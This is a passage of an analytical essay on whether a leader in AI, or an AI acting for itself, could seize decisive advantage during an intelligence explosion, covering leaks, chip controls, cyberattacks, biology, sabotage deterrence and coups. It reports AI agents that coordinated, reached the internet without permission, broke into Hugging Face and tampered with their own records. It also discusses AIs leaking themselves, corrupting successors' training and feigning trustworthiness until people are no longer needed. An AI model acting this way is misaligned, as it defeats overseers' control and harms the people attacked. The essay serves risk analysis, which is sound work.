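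Something like this already happens on a small scale. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own AI research, as well as distilling them.

Whitfill's argument is strongest if the follower has stolen GPT-8, because it could then start improving that model immediately. A follower that only rents GPT-8 can use it for research but still has its own weaker model to improve. It would have to rediscover the unpublished methods behind GPT-7 and GPT-8, though with much better help than OpenAI had when it developed them.

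OpenAI could keep GPT-8 for internal use and sell a weaker model, a model that is good at only a few things, or products the AI has made, such as software or drug designs. It could also limit how much each customer uses. If automated research takes a huge amount of computing power, such a limit would stop a rival laboratory from using the model for that research while hardly affecting customers who want help with a spreadsheet. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026 and did not release its Fable 5 model to the public until June.

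Delaying a model's release gives the leader a bigger advantage when progress is fast. If the leader's software doubles in efficiency every six months, a three-month delay makes its internal AI about 1.4 times as efficient as its public model. If efficiency doubles every month, the same delay makes the internal AI eight times as efficient. A follower doing its research with the public model would then find it very hard to overtake the leader.

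The leader has a strong reason to keep selling during the gradual phase, because waiting gives up revenue and a competitor two months behind may take its customers. But chips that serve customers can't also run AI researchers, and during a software intelligence explosion the leader might decide that the research is worth more than the sales.

### When AIs hold the secrets

When Kokotajlo and Davidson discussed whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, they also argued about leaks. Kokotajlo claimed that spying would not speed up along with research, and that the amount of spying would fall. Once AIs do all the research, no human needs to know the important secrets, and a human spy can't get a job in a company that consists of AIs in a data center. He thought stopping those AIs from leaking would be much easier than stopping an entire industry of people, and that a leader further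 into the intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack.

Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought they accounted for only a small part of how technology spreads. He guessed that OpenAI had given away more by selling its early reasoning model o1 and publishing information about it than it had lost to spies. What we know about the present gap mostly supports him, since distillation, published research and rented chips require no spies at all. (Successful spying would of course be hard to see.)

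I think Kokotajlo is too confident that the secrets would be safe with the AIs. Some people would still have to supervise them, and a supervisor who can ask the AIs anything could learn more in an afternoon than any one researcher knows today. A rival would need to recruit only one such person. Kokotajlo's argument also depends on the AIs doing as they are told. An AI with its own goals might send a rival the company's secrets or a copy of itself. And the leaks would stop only after AIs had replaced the researchers, so former employees would still know everything the company discovered before then.

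Kokotajlo used *AI 2027* as a guide to how much a follower's own AI would help it copy the leader. In that scenario, when the leader's AI is making algorithmic progress 100 times as fast as people would, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that such a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast.

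But Davidson pointed out that the follower might not have to rely on its own AI. If two American projects are about equally advanced, they will compete to sell their AI to German companies, which can use it to copy American technology. If there is only one American project, and it invented the technology itself, it has good reason to refuse to sell to them. Today's gap of two to four months between the American companies looks more like Davidson's first case. A speed-up that pulled one of them far ahead would move us toward the second, and its lead would then make its secrets easier to keep.

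### Could a small country hold its lead?

When Kokotajlo claimed that even a small country could outgrow the world, he meant one with a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027*. He started on an example in which Israel has 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States has more than ten times as much, but he dropped it because he thought the United States would catch up "pretty fast" with that many chips.

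A simple calculation supports his claim. Suppose the small country's software doubles in efficiency every month, so that it is 64 times as efficient as its rival's when the rival reaches the threshold six months later. Suppose also, as Gan does, that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. A rival with ten times the chips would then do research about 3.2 times as fast, gain more than two doublings a month on the leader, and catch up in less than three months.

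When its lead peaks, the small country has software 64 times as efficient as its rival's but only a tenth as many chips, so it has only about six times as much effective compute. That is well below the 16-fold margin needed for decisive action in the earlier example.

Kokotajlo replaced this example with one in which Israel has superintelligence and the United States needs six more months to get it, a setup he admitted was unlikely. If everything is moving 100 times as fast as usual, six months equals 50 years of military progress, and he asked what Israel's army could do to the American army of 50 years earlier. The answer is probably a lot, if Israel could build the weapons in time. But the revised example still assumes that the larger country's chips don't help it get there sooner, which was the problem with the original.

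### Keeping chips from followers

Chip restrictions are meant to stop China from having this kind of advantage. According to Anthropic, Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese laboratories have partly made up the difference with American chips. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. This was possible because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

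Anthropic wanted Congress to close this gap, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to do so. Companies now need a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were tightening their defenses against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the rule and these defenses together as a crackdown on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on.

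Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power, mostly from providers outside China. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, adds that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, may not arrive until mid-2027. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. These forecasts come from unnamed sources and were made within days of the rule taking effect.

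Slower releases would increase the lag, because a model gets a month more out of date every month until it is replaced. A company's best model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. Moving from six-month to 12-month releases would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last one was. China's overall lag would grow by less if other Chinese companies released good models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

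Anthropic thinks that stricter chip controls and an end to distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The largest gap in Epoch's data since 2023 was 14 months, so Anthropic is hoping for a lead close to or above the historical maximum. If a late speed-up brought one doubling a month, a 12-month lag would eventually produce a gap of about 4,000-fold.

Some people worry that a shortage of chips will push Chinese laboratories to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding such methods also takes a lot of computing power. Skeptics of a software intelligence explosion make the same point about the leader. If chips limit research as much as Anthropic suggests, export controls will hold followers back, but a leader with millions of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips won't speed up much either.

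Export controls also don't slow one American company relative to another. They might give the United States a one-year lead over China while each American company stayed only two to four months ahead of the next. In that case, no company could act alone unless it pulled away from its American rivals or the government merged them into a single project.

### What a late speed-up would change

Published research and staff who change jobs would probably help rivals much less during a speed-up. A leader that expected to win would stop publishing, and people still take months to change employers and explain what they know. The leader could also keep rivals from distilling or renting its best model by not selling access to it.

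Stealing a model would help a follower more than learning a leaked idea, which is soon out of date when software doubles every month. A stolen model can do AI research, so the thief can put it to work on the next version the same day. This is the most favorable form of Whitfill's argument. How well the follower can keep up then depends on its stock of chips.

That stock of chips would mostly be settled before the speed-up began, because chip controls work slowly. Moonshot, for example, expects to feel much of the effect of the November rule in 2027. If the speed-up lasted a year, a government that waited until AI was doing most AI research would be too late to change who had the chips during it. A follower that already owned plenty of chips would still have them, however well the leader kept its secrets.

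Secrecy can't stop a follower from making the same discoveries independently. If a follower is four months behind and relies on its own research, perfect security only prevents that lag from shrinking. To lengthen the lag, the leader needs more chips than the follower, better methods that nobody else finds, or a way to interfere with the follower's research.

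## Whether AI already in wide use raises the bar for a late leader

By the time AI does most AI research, companies, governments and armies will have been using weaker AI for years. That may make the world much harder for a late leader to overpower than it is today. AI that could easily defeat the computer networks and armed forces of 2026 might fail against those of 2030, even if nobody else had AI as good.

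Years of AI use could raise D, the margin that decisive action requires, so far that no window for such action opens. They could also lower D, which would keep the window open for longer.

### Repairs and guards

Some of the protection that weaker AI provides will last. Once a company has used AI to find and remove a flaw in its software, even an attacker with far better AI can't exploit that flaw. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists more secure software among the effects Drexler expects from AI, and adds that it may be strategically important.

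An AI that watches for intruders gives less lasting protection, because a much more capable intruder may know how to look innocent. At one bank, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. Unlike a late leader, that criminal probably had no better AI than the bank did.

Rivals that had automated part of their own research could also recover from a surprise more quickly. They might understand a new attack and design a defense within days, so the leader could not count on using the same method twice and would need to do most of the damage with the first attack.

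Jackson (2026) writes in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that governments, too, are rapidly adopting AI for everything from administration to national defense. This adoption should make them harder to defeat, as long as they can still trust the AI during an attack. Chan and colleagues think the spread of AI could help preserve the balance between states and institutions, but warn that this balance works only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

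### How wide use could help the leader

Others may rely on the leader's own AI for their defenses. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gives selected organizations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. They use the model through Anthropic's service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A leader that wanted to attack its customers could cut off their access, or leave them with an old model while it attacked with a new one.

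If the AI itself were trying to take over, the same model might be both attacker and guard. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to take hacking tests separately, but instead coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Defenders can avoid depending on the leader by running open-weight models on their own machines, but those models are several months behind in hacking.

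Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI planning to destroy civilization would first need to be able to run power plants and factories without people. The researcher Vadim Kosoy replied that automating infrastructure makes this easier and also gives a hostile AI more weaknesses to exploit.

Companies are not preparing very carefully for the risks of AI agents. In a survey that Jackson cites, almost a quarter of companies already using AI made at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Jackson expects frequent accidents when companies put agents into complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another. An attacker could also cause the same failures on purpose.

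Many organizations use the same software, so one flaw can expose all of them. If laboratories also keep their strongest models private during a speed-up, everyone else has to defend themselves with much weaker ones.

### Drexler's earlier window

If Drexler is right, a chance for decisive action will come before the late speed-up. In remarks that Issawiki quotes, he calls it extremely implausible that humanity will face high-level AI without first having AI that could be decisive when used by "ingenious, well-resourced human actors". Any fast takeoff would then probably begin in a world that a slow takeoff had already changed greatly. He thinks people who expect otherwise have failed to imagine how others could exploit AI of intermediate ability.

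The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt expects the first AI able to perform a pivotal act to reason about consequences only in certain domains, as AlphaGo reasons about moves in Go but not about the physical world. This only partly reassures him, because some domains are broad enough for a misbehaving AI to cause serious trouble.

Sotala's essay suggests that a narrow system might be enough for an actor to dominate, because the actor needs only some form of attack that beats the corresponding defense. Where attacking is easier than defending, a fairly small edge in one crucial skill might be enough.

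In the invented example from the first section, the leader's margin was a steady three units in the gradual phase, and decisive action required ten. Suppose that in one field the requirement starts at two, because nobody has built defenses yet, and rises to ten as defenders adopt AI. A window for decisive action is open from the beginning, closes when the requirement passes three, and reopens only during the speed-up. If somebody used the early window, it would matter more than the late one, since there might be no independent rivals left by the time the late one opened.

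But several actors would probably reach this kind of AI within months of one another, so Christiano's objection applies here too. And the owners of a narrow system would have to do everything else themselves. If they could disable an enemy's computers, for example, they would still need a way to make the enemy surrender.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Cybersecurity is the best test of these arguments because AI has already changed both attack and defense there. In the weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

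For a few weeks, Anthropic alone knew of serious flaws in software that billions of people use. This is probably the closest anyone has come to Drexler's scenario, but it is unclear how much Anthropic could have done with this knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn, a journalist who covered the tests, notes that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

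Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations in June. But most of the world's hospitals, town councils and small companies did not get access and had to wait for their suppliers to send fixes.

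Those repairs came slowly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. The usual 90-day deadline had not passed, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

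Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported. Including the unpatched ones, it knew of about 1,280 serious flaws in open-source software that nobody was known to have fixed. An owner with hostile intentions could use such a list to attack computers running that software.

A flaw remains useful to the leader for roughly

L + P months,

where L is how long defenders take to get AI that can find the flaw, and P is how long they then take to repair it and install the repair. If defenders get comparable AI after six months and need another two, the leader can use the flaw for eight months. Project Glasswing reduced L almost to zero for its members, so P became the main problem. But L would be small only if the leader wanted it to be. A leader that intended to attack would not start such a program.

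### Finding flaws and using them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding flaws from developing *exploits*, which are working methods of attack. It combines about 15 tests, most of them about exploits, and estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months.

The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 major organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they and Anthropic had also spent much more on looking for them. The startup AISLE said even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

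This division favors defenders while progress is gradual. A defender mainly needs to find flaws, and widely available models are already good at that. An attacker also needs to build an exploit, which is where the leader's advantage is clearest. Building exploits also helps defenders, because it shows them which reported flaws are real. If a late speed-up made one laboratory much better at exploits than everyone else, attackers without its AI would be no more dangerous than before. But the laboratory could attack every flaw that others had found and not yet fixed.

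Two cases give conflicting evidence on how much earlier repairs protect software against a better model. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had come out only in February, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

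Part of the difference may be effort, and part is probably size, since a browser contains far more code than curl. After repeated scanning, a small program may have almost no flaws left for a somewhat better model to find. In a large program, a model a few months ahead could still find hundreds more, so a late leader would probably start with large programs.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs perhaps 70 percent of websites. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) reports that researchers had suspected a weakness in PHP since 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it. In August 2026, the security company Calif found a critical flaw in PHP with help from an OpenAI model, during an OpenAI-funded audit. Google's security company Wiz independently found two such flaws weeks later, using Google and OpenAI models.

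The flaws let an attacker run programs on a vulnerable server without logging in. Details reportedly leaked before the planned announcement, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Calif said it had used only generally available models. Calif thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model.

This suggests that the spread of AI helps defenders. Nobody needed a secret model to find the flaws, and two teams found them within weeks of each other. A leader that kept a list of flaws secret would therefore keep losing some as other people found the same ones, though it would find new ones faster during a speed-up.

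But the repairs explain less of the lack of damage than the timeline suggests. Attackers had been trying to exploit the bug since October 17, four days before the repairs came out. On October 22, more than 41 million PHP services on the internet were still running vulnerable versions and only about a million, or about 2 percent of the total, were running fixed ones, according to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, adds that many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

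Attackers mostly failed because the flaws were hard to exploit. Security staff told Greig that an older protection, which shuffles where a program keeps things in memory, was stopping the attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks went offline as a precaution, and that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said no attack had yet succeeded.

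By October 26, a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on his decoy servers, whose setup made them unusually easy to attack. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that there was still no known successful attack on a real organization. However, the security company Trail of Bits said it had built an exploit that reliably gave complete control of servers with ordinary settings. It kept the exploit private.

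Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the alarm was an overreaction. For the question of a late leader, it matters more that somebody had a reliable exploit within days, while nearly all the vulnerable servers were probably still unrepaired. Trail of Bits was on the defenders' side and had committed its research staff to the OpenAI program that paid for the audit (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*). A hostile leader with better AI could probably have built the same exploit and used it.

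False alarms and failed attacks can still be useful if they prompt organizations to repair their systems. Organizations that make repairs because they fear criminals will also be harder for a late leader to attack. OpenAI's president expects ordinary attackers to become more capable within months (Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*). If criminals had no AI until the speed-up began, organizations would be under much less pressure to make these repairs beforehand.

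### Breaking into everything at once

Security experts often say that defenders have to succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Sotala, citing Bruce Schneier, uses this to argue that a small advantage may be decisive. This is true of a thief or a terrorist, but a leader that wants to stop rivals from fighting back has to disable nearly everything they could use to do so. If one important system survives, the attack may have failed.

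Suppose a leader has to disable 20 separate systems, and each attack has a 90 percent chance of success. The chance that all 20 succeed is about 12 percent. For a 90 percent chance overall, each attack would need about a 99.5 percent chance of success. So a modest defense on each of many systems can greatly raise the required gap.

This calculation assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. If all 20 systems use the same software, a single flaw could open all of them, and the chance of complete success might be close to 90 percent. Shared suppliers are therefore much more useful to a late leader than to a thief. The same is true of AI models if half the world's networks rely on one company's model to guard them.

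### Biology

In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues write, threats and defenses could both move at the speed of AI. Once someone has written a fix, copying it takes almost no effort. But in the PHP case people took days or longer to install the fix, which suggests that this view is too optimistic. Biology is much worse for defenders. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, deliver them and give them to each person.

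Suppose a disease starts with 100 cases and the number doubles every four days. After 80 days, more than 100 million people have caught it. If AI cuts the time needed to design a vaccine from a month to a day, but production and delivery still take six months, the vaccine arrives long after the outbreak has reached most people. In that case, better AI in the defenders' laboratories would hardly raise the bar for a late leader.

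Defenders would need things that work before anyone has identified the disease, such as stored masks, cleaner indoor air and spare factories. They could use the gradual phase to build these, with or without AI. Chan and colleagues warn that AI that is good at biology could arrive before anyone has adequate safeguards against its misuse.

Human groups have a strong reason not to use disease as a weapon, because it would spread back to them. Sotala points out that an AI has no body to infect and might not be deterred in this way. It would still hurt itself if it depended on people for electricity and repairs. Biology therefore offers very little to a late leader that wants to rule a living population, but an AI takeover would gain more from people's slow defenses in biology than in any other domain.

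### How large a gap would cancel the protection

Nobody has measured this, but the 2026 cases allow rough guesses. The table gives the gaps in months of AI progress at the ordinary pace.

| Domain | What weaker AI is likely to add | Gap that might cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected software | Almost nothing, if nobody installs the repairs | Little or none |
| Large, well-maintained software | Fewer flaws and quicker repairs | About six months |
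| Small programs that AI has scanned many times | Hardly any flaws left | A year or more |
| Biology | Faster design of tests and vaccines | Little or none, while production stays slow |
| Armed forces | Better planning and more automated weapons | Probably several years, plus time to build weapons |

The six-month figure for large software is based partly on Firefox and partly on the Chrome tests described earlier. In those tests, Kimi K3 exploited none of the flaws, while the best American models, which are perhaps four to eight months ahead, exploited about half. The figure for small programs relies mostly on curl and could easily be wrong. The armed forces row is the least certain because it depends on how much of an army a leader could disable by hacking and how much it would still have to fight.

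If overall progress became four times as fast, a follower four months behind would end up with a gap equal to 16 months of ordinary progress, which would cancel most of the protection in software. If progress only doubled in speed, the gap would equal eight months, and the best-maintained systems might stay secure. But many defenders would be further behind than the leader's closest rival. If they had to wait another three months for that rival to release its AI, a fourfold speed-up would eventually put them 28 months of ordinary progress behind the leader.

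Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of where an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one. The guesses above support this for breaking into computers, but less so for disarming a rival, because a state can keep its most important weapons off shared networks and have people operate them by hand. Those precautions would still work against a leader years ahead in software, whereas an AI security system bought in the gradual phase might be useless within months.

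## What an actor would need in order to use the window

To use a large enough lead, an actor (a company, a government or an AI acting for itself) would need that lead to be in a field where better thinking quickly produces results. It would also need AI it can trust, spare chips, cooperation from the people it depends on, a fair idea of where its rivals stand, and an action whose effects last after those rivals catch up. None of these is obviously impossible, but the actor would need all of them in the same few months.

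### Which actions fit into a few months

According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI would accelerate progress most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and least where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

Suppose a project needs *h* months of thinking and *p* months of building, testing and waiting. If AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast, the project takes

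h/s + p months.

Suppose people would need four years to design a weapon and another four to test and manufacture it. If AI designs it 30 times as fast, the project still takes more than four years. The window in the earlier worked example, with a follower six months behind, lasted about ten months. An action fits into that window only if its physical part takes less than ten months, however fast AI does the rest.

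Better planning can shorten the physical part somewhat, for example by replacing some tests with simulations. But Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI might have to wait for experiments, specialized materials and regulators. A leader could build factories before the window opened, but would have to guess what its future AI would use them to make.

| Kind of action | What slows it down | Could it fit into ten months? |
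|---|---|---|
| Research that needs only computers, including much safety research | Chips, and the time people need to check results | Easily |
| Repairing software or breaking into it | Slow installation of repairs, equipment that is off the network | Probably |
| Persuading governments or bargaining with them | The pace at which people decide | Perhaps |
| Making a new kind of weapon in large numbers | Testing, factories, materials | Probably not |
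| Outgrowing every other economy | Construction | No |

The quickest actions also tend to be the easiest to undo. A government can repair its disabled computers, and a treaty partner can change its mind. A leader that chose a slower action would probably lose its lead in AI long before finishing, and would then have only a few months' head start in manufacturing over a rival with equally good AI.

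An actor's values also affect how much ability it needs. Sotala observes that an AI with no concern for human life can use crude, destructive methods, while one that wants to protect living people needs subtler ones. A responsible leader would therefore need a larger margin than a reckless one.

### AI that the leader can trust

A leader that gave its AI a task this large could not check every step and might get only one try. It would therefore need much better grounds for trusting the AI than a company needs today to let an AI write code.

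An actor might well have worse grounds for trusting its AI when progress is fast. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson warned that the fast period could come just as dangerous new abilities appeared and existing methods of controlling AI stopped working. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and expertise to notice problems. An AI with the wrong goals could also corrupt the training of its successors. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

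Small doubts about each generation of AI add up. Suppose six generations separate the first AI that can do all AI research from one that can act decisively, and each has a 95 percent chance of passing on the goals that people intended. The chance that the last generation still has those goals is then about 74 percent. At 99 percent per generation, it is about 94 percent. Nobody can currently measure these chances.

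Testing could reduce the doubt, but it uses up some of the lead. In the worked example, the window opened only if the leader was more than four months ahead. If the leader has a six-month lead and spends two months testing each AI before relying on it, while the follower tests nothing, the usable lead shrinks to four months and the window doesn't open. Two months is less time than companies now take to train a leading model.

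An AI acting for itself avoids most of this problem, because nobody has to trust it with the decisive task. It only has to keep people's trust until it no longer needs them. This is one reason taking over might be easier for an AI than for people who control one.

### Chips and people

The leader can use each chip to improve its AI or to run the AI that carries out the action, but not both at once. Suppose again, as Gan does, that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. If the leader in the worked example moves half its chips off research when the speed-up begins, the window shrinks from ten months to a little over five weeks. If the leader waits until the window opens before moving them, the window lasts just under seven months. The loss is large because the follower keeps all its own chips on research.

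The leader also needs people to cooperate, or at least not to interfere. A company's data centers are at known addresses, use electricity from the public grid and are within reach of the police, so the company would need its government's support or would have to act before the government understood what was happening. A state has more authority, but many more people take part in its decisions and could object to them or leak them.

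Employees could object too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. A company with many such employees would struggle to organize a secret bid for power, though less so once AI had replaced them. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that automating important state functions could let someone seize power with less human support.

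Leaders would have to decide faster than usual. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would have chosen quite differently and taken far more risks. A window of ten months leaves more time than that, but if software doubles in efficiency every month, officials who debate for three months will be deciding about AI that is already out of date.

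### Knowing when to act, and making the result last

To judge its margin, a leader has to know what its rivals have in private. Misjudging it could be disastrous. If failure meant a major war, and the leader thought that ten times as bad as success would be good, it should act only if it were more than about 91 percent sure of success. Several actors in turn could have a real window and let it pass because they weren't sure enough.

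The action's effects must also outlast the window. In the worked example, the follower catches up with the leader after 18 months. Stopping the follower for half a year would only delay this. Even Yudkowsky's toy example, in which an AI destroys all the other AI chips in the world, would not be enough by itself, because factories could make more.

A leader could hold its rivals back by force for as long as necessary, but that would amount to ruling the world in at least one important respect. Otherwise, it would have to use its lead to ensure that it no longer mattered if others caught up. For example, it might develop a reliable method for making AI safe and share it with everybody, or negotiate limits on AI that each side could verify. This is probably the hardest requirement for anyone who wants to end the danger without taking power.

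### Rivals who see the window coming

Rivals may not wait for the leader to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one state tries to get sole control of superintelligence, others will sabotage the project. Each state can foresee this, so none has much to gain from trying. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards.

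Advanced AI is currently an easy target for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it depends on enormous data centers that are hard to put underground, on fragile supply chains and on laboratories with poor security. Protecting all of these would take time and money that a company would rather spend on staying ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tell one another which activities would provoke sabotage, with fully automated AI research as the clearest case, and to try mild measures before severe ones. Inspections could later replace some spying.

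Even modestly effective sabotage could prevent the window from opening. In the worked example, the leader's margin becomes decisive about three and a half months after the speed-up begins. If its rival notices by then and stops the leader's research for a little over two months while continuing its own, the leader's margin never becomes decisive. But if the leader strikes back and the rival loses two months as well, the leader keeps its lead. Sabotage therefore helps a rival most when the leader can't respond in kind or doesn't know whom to blame.

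The follower also has to notice the leader's breakthrough in time to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centers, which are fairly easy to watch, may be poor guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers because much of the advance was in its algorithms. A state that relies on chips and data centers as signs of progress might miss a real breakthrough, or it might attack a data center meant only for ordinary customers. Each side might also attack first because it expects the other to attack. Spying to measure a rival's progress can also look the same as spying to steal its models.

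Arnold's problem is particularly severe in a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new buildings or chips. From outside, a data center running AI researchers may look the same as one answering customers' questions.

Critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, say that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push states toward less alarming methods and make them spend resources on protection. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the limits on AI development too unclear and too hard to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a determined state from making progress.

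David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, also argues that automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anybody could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts say months or years. The speed-up models described earlier support them, though three and a half months would give two governments that had never discussed the subject little time to respond.

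Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these objections apply to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is partly right. The claim that rivals will try to interfere is much more convincing than the claim that their threats will keep the peace, and a leader planning to use the window has to worry about interference even if the threats don't keep the peace. Good intentions may not protect the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. They add that a state with a weak AI program might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

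The leader's AI could also respond badly to threats. Sotala notes that an AI in immediate danger of destruction might attack before it was sure it could survive on its own.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The United States did not use the monopoly even to stop the Soviet program.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, now better remembered for opposing nuclear weapons, floated the idea of a preventive war. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and it failed.

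Several of the requirements were missing during the American nuclear monopoly, which looked less decisive to the people who would have had to use it than it does in hindsight. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

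The United States also misjudged how long it had. In 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. If anyone in Washington was waiting for a larger stockpile before confronting the Soviet Union, they had four years less than they expected.

The American nuclear monopoly is some evidence that a large lead can go unused, especially when using it would mean killing millions and persuading a democracy to start a war just after another had ended. But it is only one case, and AI differs in ways that could make its owner bolder. Unlike a stock of bombs, a lead in AI can increase itself, because AI can help design better AI. AI might also offer ways to disable a rival without mass killing, which would remove the strongest moral objection. And the owner of advanced AI might need hardly anybody to carry out orders, whereas American presidents needed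 scientists, aircrews and generals.

Other differences would make a lead in AI harder to use than the American nuclear monopoly was. China and Russia can now threaten American cities with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1946. A leader in AI would also probably have months rather than years to build up a force. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to turn a new technology into control of other countries than of how restrained the next leader would be.

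### Should anyone plan to act alone?

As the first section explained, Critch objected that planning a pivotal act would frighten other laboratories into trying to act first. The deterrence argument extends this objection to states with armies. Such a plan also has to be secret, so few people outside the project could point out its mistakes.

The plan would be dangerous even if it worked. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and AI could replace many of these. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to one head of government or company, secret loyalties built into AI used across a state, and a few people having sole access to the best systems. A laboratory that planned to save the world by itself would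 need at least some of these things. Outsiders would have no good way to distinguish it from one planning a coup, and its leaders might later decide to seize power.

The measures that guard against such a seizure would also obstruct a well-meaning leader. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

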